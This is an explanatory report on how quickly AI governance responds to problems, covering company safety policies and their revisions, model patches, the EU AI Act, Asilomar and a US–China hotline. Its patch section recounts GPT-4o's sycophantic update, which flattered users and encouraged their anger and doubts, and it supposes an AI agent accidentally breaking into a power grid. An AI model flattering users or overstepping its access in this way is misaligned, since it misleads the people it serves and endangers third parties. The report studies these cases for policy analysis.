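Research on how people steer supports using fast and slow control together. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) had people follow a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the steering wheel. The errors from the bends and the jolts roughly added up, which suggested that a slow planning system and a fast reflex could be analysed separately. In their mathematical model, combining a fast but inaccurate loop with a slow but accurate one produced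 smaller errors than using two identical loops with the same resources. A patch is like the reflex, and a statute is like the planning. The analogy is loose because the result assumes that each loop deals with its own disturbance, while patches and statutes often address the same problem.

Other correction rules give different results. Friedman used delays to argue against frequent adjustment of economic policy, but *Stabilization Policy and Lags* (Cooper and Fischer, 1972) found that longer delays called for stronger correction, provided that policy responded to how fast the economy was moving as well as its distance from the target. Unpredictable delays were a reason for caution. The economy in their model also returned to its target without help, whereas the gap in the equation above grows for as long as nobody acts. A regulator could similarly track how quickly incidents are increasing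 as well as how many there are.

The fixed delay is another simplification. The economist A. W. H. Phillips used electronic simulators to study government policy in the 1950s. When he replaced the simple delays in his earlier models with more realistic ones, he found that stabilisation was more complex than he had thought (*Stabilisation policy and the time-forms of lagged responses*, 2010, first published in 1957).

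### Foresight, strategy and irreversible harm

The rule-makers in the feedback equation respond only to what has already happened. Real rule-makers can sometimes see a problem coming, and the steering model of Nakahira and colleagues accounts for this by subtracting advance warning from the delay. A cyclist who sees a bend early enough can plan a slow, accurate turn. Likewise, a legislature that starts work a year before a need arises cuts its effective delay from 20 months to eight, which reduces the smallest steady gap from 4.5 years of growth to 1.8.

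However, warning may come late. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a process in which each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next, until growth becomes infinite and the model breaks down. It estimates how soon an ideal observer, who sees every improvement and knows what pattern of acceleration to look for, could distinguish this process from steady growth with a 5% risk of error. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, detection takes about seven months on average, leaving ten months before the model breaks down. If each improvement doubles capability, detection takes 17 months and leaves less than two. These times are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that progress in large jumps would give governments less notice.

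AI might also shorten the delay by doing some of the oversight work. In a second model, Li and colleagues assign a fixed share of AI labour to oversight and the rest to improving capabilities. Changing the share usually alters the dates but not whether oversight keeps pace in the long run. Whether it keeps pace depends mostly on how much extra labour helps each kind of research and how quickly the problems in each get harder. Li and colleagues caution that fixed safety spending can still be useful because it can affect how much time people have to intervene.

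The equation also assumes that the people under the rules don't react strategically to the regulator's delay. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) adds such reactions. Simulated agents gain from breaking a norm, and an institution punishes them according to an outdated measure of how many are breaking it. The same π/2 threshold appears, but the swings stay bounded. In simulations with 240 agents, those with fixed habits never caused large swings. Agents that responded at once to the current risk of punishment were stable without delay, but produced large swings in 96% of runs once the delay reached eight steps. Agents that learned from past punishments were somewhat more stable, with large swings in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps.

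These percentages are weak evidence about real companies, but the mechanism is plausible. A developer that notices a regulator is still working through last year's cases may choose that moment for a risky release. Itkin also finds that a regulator that switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment can withstand less delay than one that responds gradually.

The equation's most important omission is irreversible harm. It treats every gap as one that rule-makers can close later without loss. If an attacker uses a model to poison a water supply, a better rule the following year does not help the victims. The important measure for such harm is the chance of a disaster while the gap is open. At an assumed 1% a month, that chance is about 0.2% over one week and 18% over 20 months. Some harms can happen on the day of release, such as the loss of control over a model once people have downloaded its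 weights. Even a one-week response is too slow for these. The remaining option, which Sienicki and Sienicki mention, is to postpone the release until the safeguard is ready.

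## Company safety policies and model patches

Developers mostly decide for themselves when to hold a model back, and their safety frameworks set out how they will decide. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act and US medical device regulation. Rost rated developers' voluntary commitments as having the weakest design of the six, but included them because in practice they govern the most capable systems.

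### From a named danger to a decision

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such a framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, the company sets a threshold for models that could be used to make chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

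Staff then test the model, for instance by comparing how well people perform a task with and without its help. The results are often unclear. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest redraft of Anthropic's policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post setting out his own views. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

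The ASL-3 safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for reporting ways around the filters, checks on trusted customers who are exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees who choose some of the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs approval from both bodies only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the risk unavoidable.

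The same two officers can propose a change to the policy itself. The board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, four to six weeks apart, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. Larger changes take longer to prepare. Karnofsky had pushed for the February rewrite for about a year.

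Thresholds can change too. In February Anthropic set a threshold for automated AI research: a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July it had revised this definition twice. Under the current version, a steady overall rate of progress does not count, even if AI is doing much more of the work to offset a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize." That is believable, because the company has to judge how much of any speed-up comes from AI rather than from extra staff or computing power. But a company also has the most reason to redefine a threshold when its models are getting close to it, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the revisions.

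### How much the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They published each company's score on each criterion, along with the passage it was based on and their reasoning.

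Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the 12 would score 54%, so known methods could make up much of the shortfall. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most did not provide for a dedicated executive risk officer.

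Vague wording also lowered companies' scores. In many frameworks, the company says it "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider reading such a framework can't predict what the company will do, or show afterwards that the company broke a commitment.

The scores cover only what companies have put in writing, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. They also scored the frameworks before several companies rewrote them in 2026.

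### What changes between versions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through those rewrites and earlier ones, covering 12 revisions by seven developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. A commitment was any statement of what the developer does, will do, intends to do or may do. Zhu classed each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. A change counted only if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but renumbering a section did not. Zhu classed a commitment as weakened if a change strengthened it in one respect but weakened it in another.

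For each change, Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes a reader could not identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 44 of 79 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 of 86 |
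| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 24 of 32 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 of 27 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 54 of 81 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 18 of 21 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 17 of 24 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24 of 42 |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers weakened 148 commitments, removed 31, moved 8, strengthened 54 and added 151. A reader of the accounts could not have identified 252 of these 392 changes, or 64%. For 134 of these, the account named the commitment or its group but not what had happened to it, and the other 118 were not mentioned at all. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for models that accelerate AI research "substantially", with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example.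 The next version replaced this with "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI's earlier framework promised to keep enabling external research and government access. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

Zhu reports that, across all 12 revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. If additions are counted as improvements, the share falls to just under half, though a new commitment to publish a report may not make up for the loss of a commitment to stop. Readers could not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, but similar shares went completely unmentioned (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings). Developers usually mentioned the areas they had loosened, but often too vaguely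 for readers to see what they had given up.

The coding is the study's main weakness. A version of Anthropic's model Claude coded the documents first, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second human coded the documents. The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had weakened, but much less on whether the developer had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% figure is less certain than the direction of change.

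Publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit solves much of the problem and takes almost no effort. Anthropic has done this for five of its revisions. For the revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five substantive changes, but the prose summaries left out two of them. California and the EU now impose legal duties on companies that revise their frameworks, but a general explanation can satisfy those duties.

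### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), dropped that commitment and divided the old requirements into two groups. Anthropic would carry out some, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

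Anthropic added two kinds of document in return. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company went ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company calls ambitious but not binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as its bug bounty participants could. The company finished early, on 6 October 2026.

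The company's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do safety research on leading models. Karnofsky adds an internal reason. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

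That is a serious problem, because a safeguard that depends on a test works badly if the people who judge the results dread one of them. Dropping the consequence is one solution, but another is to let somebody outside the company judge the results. Version 3.0 does little of this. The company must obtain an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Since April, the trust has also been able to request one.

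Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that without the commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They say a pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas reporting that the risk is too high while justifying deployment would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new reports. Still, they came to view the change more favourably, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports would make the company more transparent. They also preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, likewise argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that giving up a commitment openly is better than breaking it quietly later. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship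 Safety Pledge* (2026), took the change as a sign that Anthropic saw a need for "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind capabilities.

Others thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said the policy bound the company. The commenter argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it.

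Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the wrong impression. But he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal, and says he always expected a new kind of policy like this to change dramatically. He thinks the policy works because missing a public target is embarrassing and because a target that leadership supports gets busy departments to cooperate. He credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, although he is unsure whether that was worth the effort.

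Embarrassment probably pushes a company to meet a target that is hard but achievable. It is a much weaker motive when the company's survival seems to be at stake, and the company can then change the target, as Anthropic did. Zhu found that even this openly debated revision was hard to follow in detail. Anthropic explained it in about 14,000 words but never mentioned, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

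A company can also hold a model back without having promised to. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up. These decisions are evidence against the view that a company will never give up revenue for safety. But a customer or regulator could not have predicted them from the company's safety policy, and has no grounds for complaint if the company ends the pause early.

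### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's pause commitment always included an exception. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. METR had suggested such flexibility in 2023 so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones. It wanted any developer that used the exception to say openly that its work was no longer safe and to press governments to restrain all developers.

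Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk competitors' models already pose.

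Each clause is reasonable for a single company, because a filter on its model prevents little harm if a rival already offers unfiltered help with the same dangerous task. But Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose one developer releases a model with no filter on a certain kind of cyberattack. A second relaxes its filter because the help is available elsewhere, and a third does the same, citing the first two. Each adds little risk by its own calculation, but attackers now have three models to choose from, and no developer has a reason to be the first to restore its filter. The developer that benefits from relaxing a safeguard also judges whether the condition for doing so has been met, often with poor information about its rivals.

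Anthropic's current policy has conditions that work in the other direction. If the company has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying development if necessary. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but will not necessarily delay development to do so. These conditions could spread good practice, but the first two require clear or strong evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and a company will seldom have such evidence.

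### Four kinds of model patch

When a problem appears after release, a developer usually responds with a model patch. The quickest kind is often a filter, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them. A filter doesn't change the model, so the model's other abilities don't suffer. But it also blocks some harmless requests, which may include a biology teacher's question about how anthrax spreads.

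One engineer can install a filter, but maintaining it may take many people. According to Karnofsky, keeping Anthropic's weapons filters running took work from departments with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff handled complaints about blocked requests and decided which customers should be exempt. Partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms also had to run the same filters.

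Developers retrain a model by showing it examples of better behaviour or rewarding it for better answers, which changes its weights. Retraining can correct faults that developers couldn't define in a filter, such as a habit of flattering users. It takes longer, because staff have to prepare data and repeat their tests, and it can make unrelated behaviour worse.

A developer can also withdraw access by closing one user's account, removing a tool such as the ability to send email, limiting a model to approved customers or taking it offline. Withdrawal works even when nobody understands the fault, but it is unpopular with people who depend on the model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after many users complained. A company withdrawing a model for safety would face the same complaints,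 although safety was not the reason for OpenAI's decision.

Finally, a developer can return to an earlier version of the model. This is often the safest choice when an update goes wrong, because staff already know how the old version behaves. It does not help if the old version has the same fault.

### The GPT-4o reversal

OpenAI used more than one kind of patch in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model told users what they wanted to hear, praising bad ideas and encouraging their anger and doubts. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

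| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to ChatGPT users |
| 25–27 April | Users complain, and staff review feedback and internal data |
| 27 April, late at night | OpenAI changes the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduces the problem |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins returning to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
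| 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and OpenAI publishes a first explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer account of the causes |

OpenAI had largely restored the old version four days after the update reached everyone. No statute could have worked as quickly. However, response time is measured from the first sign of a problem, which came before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so it went ahead with the release.

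One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so sycophantic answers scored well in the trial. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. Its safety framework did not list sycophancy as a danger, so none of the framework's thresholds applied. The patch worked quickly because the fault was obvious to millions of people within hours. A model with a less obvious fault, such as giving slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, might have stayed in use for months.

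### When somebody else has to install the fix

OpenAI could change GPT-4o for everyone at once because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can only offer a corrected file, which each user has to choose to download. Users can leave out a filter, because it is a separate program, and can undo retraining by training the model again. The developer can ask a website to take the file down or change the licence, but neither step deletes existing copies, and people may have built hundreds of modified versions the developer has never seen. Companies that run a published model for paying customers can install a filter on their own service, but somebody who wants the model for an attack will run it elsewhere.

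Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, and AI is making it more visible. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

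The count does not show how serious the flaws were or how long each had been waiting, and maintainers may have fixed some without the ledger recording it. A backlog forms because an AI system can search thousands of programs in parallel, while each report goes to a particular group of maintainers, often volunteers. They have to confirm the flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every organisation that uses the program has to install the new version. Faster searching does not shorten any of these steps, and may lengthen the wait by adding more reports.

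Developers may face a similar queue for their own models. Anthropic's automated system can now find ways around the company's weapons filters about as well as, or better than, hundreds of outside participants. Each discovery is useful only after staff have changed the filter, checked how many harmless requests it now blocks and confirmed that partner companies are running the new version.

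## How statutes, standards, professional norms and treaties are made

### The EU AI Act from proposal to postponement

A developer can patch its own model without outside approval, but an EU law needs agreement from two lawmaking bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, each adopt a position on it. Their negotiators then work out a common text for both to approve.

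The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. It did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Council adopted its position in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, and Parliament followed in June 2023. The two sides argued into the last weeks of negotiations about whether to regulate the most capable models directly. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the final law has a chapter on general-purpose models.

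The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, explains why the late change was so disruptive. The Act began as consumer-market regulation, which technical advisers in the ministries could negotiate among themselves. Once AI became a matter of economic policy and electoral politics, ministers and heads of government took over. They had little reason to trust compromises that their advisers had reached with other priorities in mind, and the Act almost failed. Sudden technological change can therefore delay legislation as well as move faster than it.

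Most of the later dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council negotiators agree on a text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply, without fines for their developers |
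| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans that legislators added in 2026 apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts (originally August 2027) |

If the last date holds, the final duties will apply more than seven years after the proposal. Legislators took about 32 months to agree on a text and another eight to complete the formalities. The rollout after the law entered into force takes another four years, more than half of the total. The rules on general-purpose models took much less time, because legislators added them late and gave them an early start date. They began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, although the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until a year later.

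On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the bill became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the extra burden on companies to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance.

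Legislators used the same bill to ban certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A legislature can evidently act faster when a suitable bill is already under consideration.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement only delays the high-risk requirements, which she considers excessive. They will be much the same when the new dates arrive, but companies have 16 more months to prepare for the first group of duties and 12 more for the second. In early December 2026, the bans, the duties on general-purpose models and most of the Act's general rules apply, but not the high-risk duties, which Emborg considers arguably the most significant part of the Act.

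### Why the standards were late

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards specify which tests an engineer has to run and what result is good enough. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard in working groups. National bodies then hold a public consultation, called the Enquiry, and normally take a Formal Vote on the result. The Commission checks whether the standard matches the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

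That publication gives a company that follows the standard a legal presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that its system meets the corresponding requirements. A company can ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance another way, but then it has to make the case itself.

The Commission sent its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. Negotiators had not yet agreed on the Act, so for the first seven months the drafters were preparing standards for a law whose main terms could still change. The drafters missed the deadline, which the Commission extended in June 2025, and then missed the new one.

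The committee's secretary gave reasons in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials. The subject is technically complex, and nobody had written such standards before. Businesses, researchers, consumer groups and charities from more than 20 countries had to agree on the content. Interest was so high that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that the standards organisations were short of resources and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. International AI standards mostly help an organisation manage its own risks, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights.

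In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures. A small group of experts already involved would finish the six most delayed drafts, which the working groups would see only for information and final comments. If the Enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the Formal Vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but a flaw that a consumer group finds during the Enquiry may not be corrected until that next version.

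One standard has completed the process. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its systems in line with the law. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, 41 months after the original request. The others are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and points their developers to a code of practice instead.

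The law came to depend on the committee's progress. Some governments called for parts of the Act to be frozen, arguing that companies could not comply without clear benchmarks. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards or similar aids were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates, but legislators kept only the fixed dates. The Act already allowed the Commission to write binding technical requirements itself, known as common specifications, if the standards bodies failed to deliver. However, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission planned to issue non-binding guidelines if standards were still missing.

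Leaving the details to a committee let legislators pass the Act without settling hundreds of engineering questions. But the committee's members then largely determined the law's timetable, although they had no authority over it. Many of them work for companies that benefit from a postponement, so they have little reason to hurry. This is not evidence that any of them worked slowly on purpose.

### Recombinant DNA and the norms of a profession

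Biologists made a norm much faster in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in some animals, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg put the experiment off.

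Two years later researchers reported a simpler method that many laboratories could use. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to raise the matter with the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but by all accounts scientists complied.

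The pause was planned to end after a meeting in February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier experiments, they recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they agreed that some experiments should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment.

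Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in two patients abroad without the required approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but many followed them. Some local politicians were unwilling to leave the decision to scientists. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of citizens to review them. The council let the work go ahead the following year under extra conditions.

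The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Experiments suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and that virus genes inserted into it were less infectious than the virus itself. The agency made its first large revision in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the pause had been a mistake. But the scientists could not have known in 1974 what the experiments would show, and the pause delayed most laboratories by less than a year.

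Several conditions made this possible. The scientists could describe the worrying experiments precisely, and few laboratories could do them. Most of these laboratories depended on public money, so one agency could enforce the rules. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and a scientist who waited seven months lost little except perhaps priority over a rival. Weakened bacteria also offered a technical solution that the meeting could agree on.

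Some of this is true of AI. Frontier developers are few, and many leading researchers have said they are concerned about the dangers. But the companies pay for their own research, so no funder can withdraw grants from all of them, and they have much more to lose from a delay than Berg's colleagues did. There is also no accepted equivalent of the weakened bacterium, which would be a model that stays useful but cannot do serious harm if stolen. In March 2023 thousands of researchers and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer agreed to one. The signers wanted companies to stop building their main product, a much larger request than Berg's call for scientists to postpone a few experiments.

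AI researchers are more likely to agree on a narrower norm, such as not publishing a working method for removing safeguards until the affected companies have had time to respond. Security researchers often do the same with software flaws. Conferences and journals could support the norm by refusing papers that ignore it, much as the NIH used its grants. This would have less influence on company researchers who never publish.

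### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

According to ALLAI's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on AI* (2024), the Council set up a committee in September 2019 and gave it two years to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022, published a working draft in July 2023 and finished the text in March 2024. The foreign ministers adopted it that May, and governments could sign it from 5 September. Eunews (2024) lists ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, the UK and the EU.

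Signing a treaty commits a government to little until it ratifies, which usually requires approval at home. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories but only one ratification in October 2026. The EU had ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The convention is not yet binding, more than seven years after work on it began. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the UK.

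Reaching broad agreement can also require concessions, as the convention's treatment of companies shows. Each party may apply the convention's obligations to private firms or deal with those firms by other suitable means. Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through the AI Act, so postponing the Act's high-risk duties also delays part of the convention's effect on companies in Europe.

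### A hotline agreed at a summit

The United States and China moved much faster in September 2026, when their leaders met in Washington. The two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials only the weekend before. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) adds that the two militaries planned a memorandum on crisis communications.

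It was quick partly because the governments left so much open. They did not say what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. They also used different names for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

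Commentators have compared a US–China channel on AI to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, with an annex specifying the cable route and the teleprinters. The line was working by the end of August. A channel also needs somebody willing to answer. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon requested a call between the defence ministers and China declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar point in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Officials who have exchanged minor warnings for a year will find it easier to judge a serious one.

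The hotline could shorten response time because one government may notice a dangerous incident before the other. If an AI agent from an American company accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, a prompt warning could help Chinese engineers shut it out and make their government less likely to mistake the intrusion for an attack. But the hotline doesn't require either country to change how its companies train or release models, and either can let the channel lapse without a vote.

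### Agreeing before or after the danger appears

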